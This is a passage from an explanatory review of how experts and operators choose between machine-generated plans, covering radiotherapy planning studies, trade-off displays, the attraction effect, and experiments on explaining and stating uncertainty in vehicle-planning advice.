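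In Reggio Emilia, observers typically agreed on whether a plan was acceptable 93% of the time for the best automated plans and 80% of the time for the plans used in treatment. Most of that gap is expected when people accept nearly every plan, since two observers who each reject 4% at random would agree about 92% of the time. But observers also agreed more often on the exact scores of the automated plans, 33% of the time compared with 20%, so those plans may also have been more consistent.

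The study also supports showing experts more than one plan. Observers typically rejected 15% of the plans that patients had received, though all had met the hospital's strict limits. Cagni and colleagues suspect that a plan looked worse beside a very good alternative, and conclude that evaluating a plan alone is extremely difficult. An oncologist who sees only one plan may approve it without knowing that a better compromise was available.

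### When the patient will receive the chosen plan

Most experiments on plan choice have no consequences for a patient. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) compared hypothetical choices with real ones at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. The researchers trained a program on the plans of 99 earlier patients. For a new patient, it finds the most similar of these patients and infers a plan from theirs.

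According to UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), oncologists compared a machine-learning plan with a human-made one for each patient, using the same criteria for both and without knowing which was which. Half of the 100 patients had already finished treatment, so the choice was a simulation. The other half were about to begin treatment and would receive the chosen plan. Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* gives the results for both halves.

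| | Simulation | Live treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning plan acceptable | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Machine-learning plan chosen | 83% | 61% | 72% |

The fall of 22 percentage points in the share chosen was statistically significant (p = 0.02, according to Hospital Healthcare). With about 50 patients in each group, the true fall could plausibly be from 5 to 39 points.

The evidence is against the simplest explanation, that the program made worse plans for the new patients. The acceptance rate fell by only six points, or three patients in fifty. Alejandro Berlin, one of the researchers, said in a talk summarised in UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* that the machine-learning plan was the better one in about 80% of cases in both halves of the study. He also reported that when it was better, oncologists chose it 92% of the time in the simulation but only 71% in live treatment. *Exploring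 the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* reports the same 21-point fall and notes that a consensus review judged which plan was superior.

These figures give a rough count of under-use, which is normally hard to observe. If the machine-learning plan was better for 40 of the 50 live patients, oncologists did not choose it for about 12 of those 40, compared with about 3 in the simulation. The harm was probably small, since most plans of both kinds were acceptable, but nobody measured what happened to the patients. The count also depends on how the reviewers judged quality, and the Italian results suggest that a different panel might have disagreed on some cases.

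Distrust of the machine can't easily explain the fall by itself, because the oncologists didn't know which plan the machine had made. They could have guessed, and Berlin raised the possibility of a bias towards one source. But UroToday's summary of his talk describes oncologists who chose the better, machine-made plan while believing that a person had made it, and wrong guesses of that kind would have helped the machine's plans.

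Thomas Purdie, the senior researcher, told Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, that when the two plans were of comparable quality, physicians seemed to go back to the kind they had used before. This preference for familiar plans could affect choices despite the blinding, because a plan can look unfamiliar even if nobody knows who made it. It also explains why the setting mattered, since an unusual plan may feel riskier when a patient is about to receive it. But it doesn't fully explain the cases where reviewers considered the machine's plan superior, unless most of those advantages were slight.

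The oncologists may also have had good reasons. A doctor who is about to treat a patient may know things the scan doesn't show and may weigh the risks of an unusual plan more carefully. The oncologists may have been less careful in the simulation, in which case the 83% was too high.

The oncologists and patients also changed between the two halves of the study, with seven oncologists taking part in the simulation and nine in the live half. In the lung study, two oncologists' preferences differed by at least 25 points on the same cases, so a change in who judged which patients could account for much of the fall. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the primary cause was a change in the treating physicians' perception and preference, but Hospital Healthcare reports that they couldn't fully account for the difference. Real stakes probably did affect the choices, but the study doesn't show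 by how much. A better test would randomly pick which of two oncologists' choices will count for each new patient, tell both oncologists the result, and then have both review the case.

The reluctance didn't last. Berlin said in 2022 that oncologists had chosen machine-learning plans for about 80% of more than 100 further patients. The researchers had spent about six months building the software and more than two years getting staff comfortable with it, and the plans appeared in the planning program that the oncologists already used. This change fits the familiarity explanation, but the later choices were not part of the same controlled comparison. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch, which licensed the technology.

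### Automated planning in 2025 and 2026

Sliders remain in use, but they haven't become the usual way to plan. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* (2026) attributes this to the work of generating the plans, navigating them and converting the chosen one into a deliverable form. To reduce the computing time, da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans*, aim to compute hundreds of plans for the planner to navigate while the patient waits. Others use navigation for specific problems. Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025), in *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, used it for ten patients to find out how much target coverage planners must give up to protect the muscles used in swallowing.

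Much of the recent work instead automates the search for one good plan, which the oncologist then approves. At Stanford, Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) had five physicians review automated and manual plans for ten head-and-neck patients without knowing which was which (*Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script*). The physicians found the automated plans acceptable in 94% of responses and the manual plans in 86%. A majority preferred the automated plan for seven patients and the manual plan for two, with one tie. Reviewers in *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2025) rated 75% of the automated plans superior to manual ones.

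Kovalchuk and colleagues compared 500 manual plans made at Stanford before the program's introduction with 500 automated plans from the first three years of its routine use. The average maximum dose to the brainstem was 3.6 Gy lower with the automated plans, and the average dose to the parotid gland (a salivary gland) on the tumour's side was 3.9 Gy lower, without any loss of target coverage. The two groups were different patients treated in different years, so factors other than the program may explain part of the difference. The second group contains only automated plans, so the comparison doesn't show how often staff rejected one.

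Researchers still disagree about what it means when an expert changes or rejects an automated plan. In *Parallel/Opposed* (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026), two physicists debate whether automated planning should minimise human intervention. Joseph Harms argues that it should not, and cites several studies in which physicians preferred automated plans less often in clinical use than in preclinical testing. *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024), which describes work on brain tumours in Toronto, is one of them. Carlos Cardenas replies with a study by Hansen and colleagues in which clinicians compared automated and manual plans blind for 30 consecutive head-and-neck patients and chose the automated plan for treatment in 29 cases.

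The Hansen result shows that real stakes don't always turn experts against a computed plan. The automated plans in that study reduced doses to healthy organs by 0.5 to 6.5 Gy, whereas Purdie described the Toronto plans as different but equivalent in quality overall. Experts may readily accept an unfamiliar plan when its advantage is obvious and fall back on habit when it isn't. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differed in cancer, software and staff.

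The debaters also draw opposite conclusions from a study of breast radiotherapy by Bakx and colleagues. In that study, 74% of the automated plans met every dose goal, and small manual adjustments raised this to 86%. Dosimetrists also adjusted 35% of the plans that already met every goal. Harms argues that this shows judgement that dose goals don't capture, while Cardenas argues that routine adjustment leads to more variation and rework without necessarily improving care. Blinded reviewers could help resolve the disagreement by comparing those plans before and after adjustment.

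Automation also makes over-trust more important, because more of the checking falls to people who didn't make the plan. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about the AI-drawn organ outlines that planning software takes as input. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested the checking of finished plans. A program outlined the organs and planned treatment for 20 prostate patients. For five of them, the researchers had deliberately entered a wrong prescription, a wrong margin around the target, or both. Five physicists then reviewed the plans as they normally would, without knowing what kind of error to look for.

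The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and raised no false alarms. Judging margins was much harder for them. Two physicists didn't comment on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught every error but also flagged many correct plans. Their reported rates imply 12 correct warnings and 31 false ones, so only 28% of their margin warnings were right.

These plans looked sound because the software had evaluated them against the wrong target. They met the dose goal for the margin someone had entered, but when the researchers applied the correct margin, the typical dose to 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the 57 Gy goal. The two physicists who ignored the margins had the correct values in their instructions, so their decision to accept the plans fits the definition of over-trust. But checking the margins carefully was also difficult, because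 margins are three-dimensional and different programs draw them slightly differently.

Labels that marked a margin as non-standard didn't help, and neither did an extra outline for comparison. Court and colleagues now plan to prevent the error with default margins for each hospital and an alert when someone changes them. Offering the oncologist several plans would not have exposed the wrong margin, since every plan would have had it.

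## Displays that show what each option gives up

The sliders that radiation oncologists use show one compromise at a time. Other displays show all the options on one screen, and the layout affects what people notice. To illustrate this, the table below adds a third objective to the five invented electrode paths. It is tilt, which is how far a path departs from a right angle to the skull (less is better).

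| Path | Clearance (mm) | Length (mm) | Tilt (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 74 | 15 |
| C | 4 | 65 | 25 |
| D | 4 | 72 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 60 | 10 |

On clearance and length alone, C still dominates D. With tilt included, no path dominates any other, because D has the least tilt.

### Five paths on different screens

A *table* gives exact values for any number of objectives, but the reader has to compare the plans. Five plans make ten pairs, and twenty make 190. Tables therefore suit a final choice between two or three plans better than a first look at twenty.

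A *scatterplot* of length against clearance shows many of these comparisons at a glance. D sits directly above C, at the same clearance but 7 mm longer. The plot also shows how much length increases with each gain in clearance. Moving from E to C adds 5 mm of length and 2 mm of clearance, while moving from C to B adds 9 mm of length and only 1 mm of clearance. But the plot has just two axes, so it leaves out tilt, which is the only reason in the table to prefer D to C.

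*Parallel coordinates* give each objective its own vertical axis, with the best value at the top, and draw each path as a line across all the axes. If two lines cross between neighbouring axes, each path beats the other on one of those two objectives. The lines for C and D meet on the clearance axis. C's line is higher on length and D's is at the top on tilt, so they cross between those two axes. All three objectives are visible, but crossings appear only between neighbouring axes, and a hundred lines are hard to tell apart. Because each axis runs from the worst value to the best, the 4 mm range in clearance also looks as large as the 20 mm range in length.

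*Sliders* need a rule that turns their positions into a plan. Electrode paths can't be blended like radiotherapy plans, so the program has to pick an existing path. *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) describes one such rule. The program rescales each objective so that the worst path in the set scores 0 and the best scores 1. It then treats the slider settings as a vector **h** and each path's scores as a vector **p**. It picks the path with the highest cosine similarity, **h**·**p** / (‖**h**‖‖**p**‖), which measures how nearly the two vectors point the same way.

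When D is removed and the paths are scored only on clearance and length, the scores are (1, 0) for A, (0.75, 0.3) for B, (0.5, 0.75) for C and (0, 1) for E. Equal settings return C. Setting clearance between about 56% and 83% returns B, which never ranks first under a weighted sum.

The rule has its own quirks because it compares proportions and ignores amounts. If D were in the set, equal settings would return D because its scores of 0.5 and 0.4 are more evenly balanced than C's, even though C is at least as good on both objectives. The program therefore has to remove dominated plans beforehand, as Shaikh and Goodrich's does. Deleting E would also change the result at equal settings from C to B, because the scales depend on which paths are in the set. The surgeon sees none of this, only one highlighted path at a time.

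*Verbal labels* are the quickest to read. A program might call A "safest", E "shortest" and C "balanced", which leaves B without a label. The label "safest" doesn't show that A is 15 mm longer than C for 2 mm more clearance. A label can also be narrower than it sounds. In Shaikh and Goodrich's program, a robot that travels "safely" stays away from obstacles but may be in full view of an enemy, because a separate label, "stealthily", covers staying out of sight.

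Designers have put more effort into showing plans than into helping people say what they want from a plan. In *From Information to Choice*, Oral, Chawla and colleagues (2023) surveyed 88 visualization tools and found that most displayed the options and criteria well. Few accommodated people's preferences, and the tools often gave people only limited ways to change the options or criteria.

*Option awareness* is a person's grasp of the options and their trade-offs. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites work by Pfaff and colleagues (2013), who gave decision-makers in emergency response interactive visual displays for exploring their options. The displays increased option awareness, and decisions became faster and more accurate. The gain in speed matters because people often object that showing more information slows decisions down. Miller considers research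 on machine support for option awareness to be in its infancy.

### Sending a robot by a quick and safe path

Shaikh and Goodrich tested four interfaces for telling a robot which path to take. The 24 participants, all but one of them students, were given written orders, such as to choose a quick and safe path. A map showed the Pareto-optimal paths in grey and highlighted the one that matched the participant's current settings. Each participant watched a 19-minute video and then used all four interfaces.

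- The *palette* gave each objective a colour, and participants mixed the colours by dragging dabs of paint together.
- The *sliders* always added up to 100, so raising one lowered the others.
- The *prism* was a coloured triangle with one objective at each corner, and participants moved the mouse over it to find a mixture.
- With *waypoints*, participants drew their own path, and graphs compared it with the best and worst computed paths on each objective.

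Accuracy was the cosine similarity between the trade-off in the order and the one the participant selected. The palette, sliders and prism all reached at least 90%, with no significant differences between them, and waypoints did significantly worse. Participants took longer with the prism than with the palette or sliders, and rated its workload higher on a standard questionnaire. Shaikh and Goodrich had expected the prism to be one of the two easiest interfaces, but participants found it hard to know where to click. Waypoints were the slowest and had the highest workload. Participants ranked the palette easiest to use, ahead of the sliders, although measured workload was about the same for both.

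The 90% is less impressive given where participants started. Each session began with an equal mixture of the three objectives, and a participant who left that mixture unchanged would have scored 82% on an order for half quickness and half safety.

The task also differs from an expert's because participants were given the trade-off in the order and had to translate it into settings that used much the same words. A surgeon who hasn't yet decided how much clearance is worth has a harder problem. The palette would help little with it, because its pie chart showed the mixture a person had asked for, not the length or exposure of the resulting path.

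The poor result for waypoints is consistent with the flight-planning study, in which pilots who drew their own routes noticed a risk that others missed, because the robot's map contained no uncertain forecast to notice and the score measured only agreement with the order. In an earlier paper on the design, *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*, Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation: the interfaces would not work for colour-blind people.

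### Choosing jet-engine brackets with imperfect advice

In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) put trade-offs and a machine's suggestion on the same screen, whereas the robot study had no adviser. In two experiments, 90 people, mostly engineering students, chose between pairs of metal brackets that hold a jet engine during handling. They could rotate each bracket in three dimensions, see how it bent under load and read its values on a graph. The first experiment, with 33 people in 2021, had two objectives, low weight and little bending. The second, with 57 people in 2023, added a third, short manufacturing time.

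The brackets came from a public design contest, and the researchers ranked them in layers. The Pareto-optimal brackets formed the first layer, those that were Pareto-optimal among the rest formed the second, and so on. In pairs with a "better" bracket, the two were at least four layers apart, and a simulated AI suggested the better one 71% of the time. In pairs without a better bracket, both came from the same layer, and the AI's suggestion was arbitrary.

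About half the people in the second experiment also saw, as an explanation, an example of another bracket the AI would have suggested. The table gives the median participant's result.

| | Two objectives | Three objectives | Three objectives, with example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better bracket when the AI was right | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Chose the better bracket when the AI was wrong | 83% | 67% | 83% |
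| Followed the AI when the brackets ranked equally | 78% | 45% | 44% |

Nandy and colleagues conclude that people under-used good advice. When one bracket was better, participants followed 57% of the AI's suggestions in the first experiment and 62% in the second. Someone who always chose correctly would have followed 71%. But a person who ignored the AI and was right 76% of the time, about the median accuracy, would match its suggestions 61% of the time by coincidence. Neither experiment had a group without AI, so we can't tell whether the advice helped, hurt or made no difference in these pairs.

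The ranking also makes some reasonable choices look like errors. Of the five electrode paths, judged on clearance and length, A, B, C and E form the first layer and D the second. But D is 8 mm shorter than A, so A doesn't dominate it, and a surgeon who prefers D to A hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The same thing happened with the brackets, where participants often turned down a correct suggestion when the suggested bracket was lighter but bent more. Some explained that strength mattered most in an aircraft, so part of the apparent under-use was a disagreement about priorities.

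When a pair had no right answer, people working with two objectives followed an arbitrary suggestion 78% of the time, when chance would give 50%, even though the graphs showed them exactly what each bracket gave up. With the third objective, they followed such suggestions no more often than chance.

Nandy and colleagues think participants in the first experiment may have used the suggestion to settle a choice they found hard, whereas many in the second explained the order in which they had considered the objectives. That may be right, but the two experiments also used different people and pairs, and took place more than two years apart, during which attitudes to AI advice could have changed. A third objective might make people less dependent on advice, but these experiments can't show that it does.

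The example-based explanations had no detectable effect. Participants split 15 to 14 on whether the examples helped. With 57 people in two groups, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A useless option that changes the choice

Even without advice, the other plans on a screen can influence a choice. Suppose surgeons care only about clearance and length, and half choose A while half choose C. Experiments on similar choices suggest that adding D, which C dominates but A doesn't, would raise C's share, perhaps to 60%, even though D shouldn't help C because it offers nothing that C lacks. This is the *attraction effect*, in which adding a dominated plan increases the share of people who choose the plan that dominates it.

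Psychologists have offered two kinds of explanation. One is that adding D makes C easier to justify, since C is at least clearly better than D. The other is that D changes how much each objective seems to matter, so length looks more important when two fairly short paths are on the screen.

Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2017), in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, tested whether the attraction effect still occurs when options are shown on a scatterplot. In their first experiment, 305 people recruited online chose between two gyms, one cleaner and the other with more varied machines. Some also saw a third gym that was a slightly worse version of one of the two. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of people who chose the better version.

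| Display | Worse version of the cleaner gym | Worse version of the more varied gym |
|---|---|---|
| Table | −6 | +20 |
| Scatterplot | +18 | +3 |

Only the rises of 20 and 18 points are good evidence of an effect. The other two changes are too uncertain to interpret, and the researchers could not explain why the results differed between the gyms. When they combined both versions, they found an attraction effect with each display.

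Real option sets are larger, so the second experiment used scatterplots of about 20 lottery tickets, and participants could win small amounts of real money. Only two tickets on each plot were Pareto-optimal, for example an 83% chance of $12 and a 50% chance of $20. Each of the 73 participants saw every pair twice, once with a cluster of dominated tickets near the first ticket and once with the cluster near the second. They chose the ticket with the better odds 15 percentage points more often when the cluster was near it than when the cluster was near the other ticket (95% interval, 10 to 22).

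These people could see which tickets were inferior, since only 3% of the pairs of choices included a dominated one, but those tickets still caused the bias.

The average for the population is probably lower than 15 points. The researchers left out people who always chose the best odds, about 27% of those who submitted answers, because people with such a firm preference could not show the effect. Counting them as unaffected would lower the average to about 10 points. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with a different design, was inconclusive. Experts may also be less susceptible than these participants, since familiarity with the subject and strong prior preferences both weaken the effect.

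### Hide the dominated plans, or mark them?

Showing only the Pareto-optimal plans could remedy this, but Dimara, Bailly and colleagues (2018) point out in *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* that doing so assumes the program knows all of a person's criteria. Brill's objection to discarding dominated plans applies here too. When the screen shows only clearance and length, D is clutter that may push surgeons towards C, but D may be the best path once tilt or an opening from an earlier operation is taken into account.

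The researchers therefore tried outlining the Pareto-optimal tickets in orange while leaving the others visible. Among 207 online participants, the bias was 11 percentage points on ordinary scatterplots and 5 with the outlines. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 12 percentage points, so the outlines may have had no effect.

Participants with outlines took about two minutes on average to make their choices, compared with nearly nine for the others. Oddly, 5.3% of their pairs of choices included a dominated ticket, compared with 2.4% for the others. Some participants with outlines may have paid less attention.

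In a second experiment, with 203 people, participants could delete dominated points from the plot. Dimara and colleagues report that this strongly reduced the bias. Choosing which points to delete also lets an expert keep a plan whose merits the program doesn't model. For example, a surgeon who remembers the earlier opening would leave D on the screen. But deletion takes time, and few experts would go through hundreds of plans one by one.

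A program could also hide dominated plans at first, list them on request, and show which plan beats each one and by how much. These experiments didn't test that design, but it would remove inferior points from the initial display while still letting experts find every plan.

Filtering cannot remove every influence of this kind. People also tend to avoid extremes and pick a plan in the middle, which psychologists call the *compromise effect*. This can happen even when every plan is Pareto-optimal. If the screen shows paths A, C and E, C is the middle one. If the program drops E for passing too close to a vessel, C becomes the path with the least clearance, and some surgeons may switch to A.

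### Evidence for and against every option

Miller imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always gives you an answer and then the reasons for it. Prudence asks what you are considering and tells you the reasons for and against it. Miller argues that current decision aids resemble Bluster and should become more like Prudence, an approach he calls *evaluative AI*.

Miller starts from the problem that people trust a computer's recommendations too much or use them too little. Explanations were meant to fix both problems, but in many experiments people hardly engaged with them. Miller thinks part of the problem is that explanations usually cover only the strengths of the recommended option and the weaknesses of the others, so they don't help a person who disagrees to develop an alternative. Research on expert judgement suggests that experts instead use intuition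 to pick out a few likely options, then look for evidence that supports or undermines each one.

An evaluative program might shorten the list of options, but it wouldn't recommend one. Miller sketches one for skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses and lists the signs for and against whichever one the doctor selects. For electrode path C, the program would list one point in favour, that it is 15 mm shorter than A. It would list two against, that its clearance is 2 mm smaller than A's and its tilt is the worst of the five. The surgeon could then ask for the same list for A or D. Miller intends this for important, infrequent decisions when there is time to explore.

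One study he cites supports only part of the proposal. Rudolph (2003) observed trainee anaesthetists diagnosing a problem. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good argument for showing evidence against an option, but a weaker one for withholding a recommendation, since the most successful trainees also began with a single answer.

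Miller also reports that only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster, but what people like may not be what helps them. He discusses experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think before they saw a recommendation slightly reduced over-trust. Participants liked those versions least, and their overall performance did not improve significantly. Miller accepts that his own approach will probably take more mental effort and that people may ignore the evidence as they ignored the explanations.

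If the evidence comes from the same model as the plans, it shares the model's errors, so a balanced list might make the surgeon more confident without making the path any safer.

*Explainable AI is Dead* is a position paper and reports no experiment, but several later studies provide evidence about parts of its argument. The bracket experiments support Miller's criticism of explanations, since the examples made no measurable difference. They also suggest that a recommendation still influences people who have full information about both options, at least with two objectives. The small gain over the network alone in the forest-fire game fits his idea of narrowing the options without ranking them. But the players saw no evidence for or against any tile, so the game tested only the narrowing.

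The experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) comes closer to testing balanced evidence, but its result is less encouraging. When the three AI advisers split two to one, participants read reasons for both answers. This seems to have made people more resistant to both good and bad advice than unanimous advice did.

Whether that resistance helps depends on how often the machine is right when it disagrees with the person. Let *p* be that proportion, and suppose the income-task rates hold for any value of *p*. One-sided advice then leads to a correct final answer with probability 0.90*p* + 0.21(1 − *p*), and two-sided advice with probability 0.46*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*). In each formula, the first number is the share of people who corrected a wrong answer, and the second is the share who kept a right one. The two probabilities are equal when *p* is about 0.47, and two-sided advice does better below that,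 where the person is right in more than half of the disagreements. A neurosurgeon whose angiogram shows vessels missing from the planner's map may well be right that often, but someone who knows no more than the machine probably isn't.

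## Operators of unmanned vehicles choosing between two explained plans

A person who supervises several drones, boats and ground vehicles at once has little time to plan each mission. A program can do the planning and offer a choice, but its designers must decide how much to show about each plan. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared three levels of explanation in a simulated defence of a military base, with college students as the operators. For each mission, the program recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup.

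Plan A was the wrong choice in three of every eight missions because the program lacked information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions. The students had that information, so accepting a wrong Plan A fits the definition of over-trust. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that the students received four messages before each mission, two of which were relevant to the task.

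Each student completed eight missions at each level of explanation:

- *The plan alone*, such as a search of one sector by a friendly boat.
- *The plan and its reasons.* A text box and a wheel-shaped chart showed how factors such as speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities had influenced the recommendation.
- *The plan, its reasons and its uncertainty.* Part of the chart or a vehicle's icon became transparent, and a line of text named the doubt, for example, "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

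The levels come from a model that Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. Its third level covers both a plan's predicted outcome and the uncertainty about that outcome, and this experiment did not separate the two.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

An operator can be right either by accepting a good Plan A or by rejecting a bad one, and an explanation may help with only one of these. In the invented example below, Plan A is right in 75 of 100 missions. The operator works through all 100 first without explanations and then with them.

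| | Plan A is right (75 missions) | Plan B is right (25 missions) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator chooses A | 60 without reasons, 72 with | 10 without reasons, 13 with |
| Operator chooses B | 15 without reasons, 3 with | 15 without reasons, 12 with |

Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 84% because the reasons make the operator more willing to agree with the program, which is usually right. The operator makes 12 fewer needless rejections but accepts three more wrong plans, so the reasons do harm overall if a wrong acceptance is more than four times as bad as a needless rejection.

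### Reasons helped, and uncertainty helped people reject

Mercado and colleagues found improvement on both counts. The first two columns below use the rates Bhaskara reports, and the last column combines them, with five right plans and three wrong ones in every eight.

| What the screen showed | Accepted a right Plan A | Rejected a wrong Plan A | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan alone | 76% | 55% | 68% |
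| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Students who saw only the plan did little better than the 62.5% they would have scored by always accepting Plan A. Adding reasons raised the rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection by similar amounts. Adding uncertainty hardly changed correct acceptance but raised correct rejection by 14 percentage points. The students must have become better at telling good plans from bad ones, because simply agreeing or disagreeing more often would have raised one rate and lowered the other.

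Each student saw three wrong plans at each level and rejected about 2.4 of them when uncertainty was stated, compared with 2.0 when it was not. The difference was statistically significant, but it rests on few decisions per person.

The extra information did not measurably change response time or workload. Students trusted the program's ability to suggest and make decisions more at the highest level of information than at the lowest. Their trust in its ability to analyse information did not change, which the researchers had expected because the information in the explanations was always accurate.

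### A follow-up that separated prediction from uncertainty

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, report a similar base-defence experiment. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), an earlier account of the experiment, describes a modified screen with most of the explanation in a separate area below the map. The lowest level of explanation included the reasons, so no participant saw the plans alone. The next level added predicted outcomes, such as which vehicle would arrive first, and the highest added information about uncertainty.

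The uncertainty statements were also more specific than in the first experiment. They named information the program lacked and the assumption it used instead, for example that a search would be short because the missing man would soon turn up. An operator who has just read a report that the man is hiding can immediately see why that assumption is wrong.

Again, performance was best at the highest level and workload did not rise. However, participants took significantly longer to decide when they had more to read. Bhaskara, working from a preliminary report, adds that participants accepted the most correct recommendations when the screen stated uncertainty but rated that version the least usable. That report gave no significance tests for these results or separate rate for rejecting wrong plans. The follow-up therefore supports showing uncertainty in general, but offers weaker support for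 the first experiment's most interesting result, the rise in correct rejections.

### When more explanation only increases agreement

A larger experiment found almost exactly the pattern in the invented table. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates chose between two vehicles in 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. They compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them. The screen showed a weight for each objective, so every mission had a right answer.

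The program recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a condition such as rain or miscalculated its effect. For half the missions, the screen showed only how much weight the program had given each objective. For the other half, it also showed graphs of how the program had scored both vehicles. If the program had left out rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph.

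The graphs raised correct acceptance from about 86% to 91%, but correct rejection did not change significantly (72% to 73%). Overall accuracy rose by about four percentage points, nearly all from correct acceptance. The students also decided faster and reported less workload, which is good if they understood the advice better but less so if they were checking it less.

The recommendation itself seems to have caused some wrong choices. In 20 practice missions without advice, the same students chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. When the program recommended the wrong one, they rejected its advice only 73% of the time. This comparison is rough, because the missions differed and those with wrong advice may have been harder.

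Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which more explanation made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. So the first experiment's results are not typical of explanations in general, or even of explanations in vehicle-planning tasks.

### Does the explanation expose what the machine lacks?

The difference may come from the source of the error. It cannot come from having an alternative ready, because Tatasciore's students had a Plan B too. In the first experiment, the program reasoned correctly from incomplete information, and the students had what was missing. Suppose the program recommends a boat because the boat is the fastest vehicle, but the commander has just sent a message that staying hidden matters more than speed. A student who sees the program's reasons, and not just its recommendation, can tell that it put speed first and that the message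 contradicts this.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* makes the same argument with a planner that considers three constraints. The operator knows that one of them is unimportant but, without an explanation, might never discover that the planner had considered it. In Tatasciore's task, by contrast, the students had no information that the program lacked. They had 25 seconds to check the program's arithmetic against the map, item by item, and a neat graph may have made that checking seem unnecessary.

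An alternative explanation is the program's error rate. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) told participants before each set of missions how reliable the program was. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, more explanation helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable program but did not prevent them from accepting too much wrong advice from the more reliable one. The program in the first experiment was wrong 37.5% of the time, so its users had good reason to read the explanations closely. If this was the cause, the benefit could shrink in practice, where errors are usually rarer.

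Both explanations could be true, and the existing experiments cannot distinguish between them. A direct test would hold the error rate constant and vary whether the program's mistakes came from missing information or from bad arithmetic.

RoboLeader is a program that suggests route changes for a convoy. In the first experiment with it, participants had information about their original route but not about the suggested one. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the program gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The benefit disappeared when the program also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"). The age was ambiguous, since fog reported an hour ago may or may not have lifted. Participants reported the least trust in the version they used best, so a rise in trust is a poor sign that an explanation is working.

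In the second RoboLeader experiment, participants had information about both routes, and giving them the reasons brought no clear benefit. It even seemed to hurt the performance of those whose questionnaire answers suggested they tended to be complacent. An explanation may therefore matter less when the display already lets people compare the options.

### A named doubt or a confidence rating

If stating uncertainty helps people reject bad plans, the simplest design is to label each recommendation with the program's confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues did this for about half of their participants, who saw on each mission whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being correct, which matched the program's actual accuracy.

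| Program's stated confidence | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% |

Participants clearly used the labels but did not benefit from them overall. Without labels, they rejected about 73% of wrong recommendations. With labels, they rejected only slightly more of the wrong recommendations marked "somewhat confident" and considerably fewer of those marked "highly confident". Fuller explanations did not change this pattern.

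A label of this kind shows people how much to trust a plan but not what to check. If the screen says "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", the operator can compare that with anything they know about the fog, such as a patrol report that it has cleared. Tatasciore and colleagues draw a similar distinction, noting that a person who reads about uncertain conditions still has to work out whether the advice holds. That may be why describing specific uncertainties in the first experiment led operators to reject wrong advice more often without accepting correct advice less often. However, no experiment described here compared the two formats directly, and the tasks differed in other ways. The airline pilots' screen used neither format and treated the storm forecast as certain.

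Confidence ratings can help when they are extreme enough. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots advice about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who also saw a graph of the system's changing confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only how reliable the system was overall. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so doing the opposite would usually have worked. Many pilots did reject all low-confidence advice, including the advice that was right.

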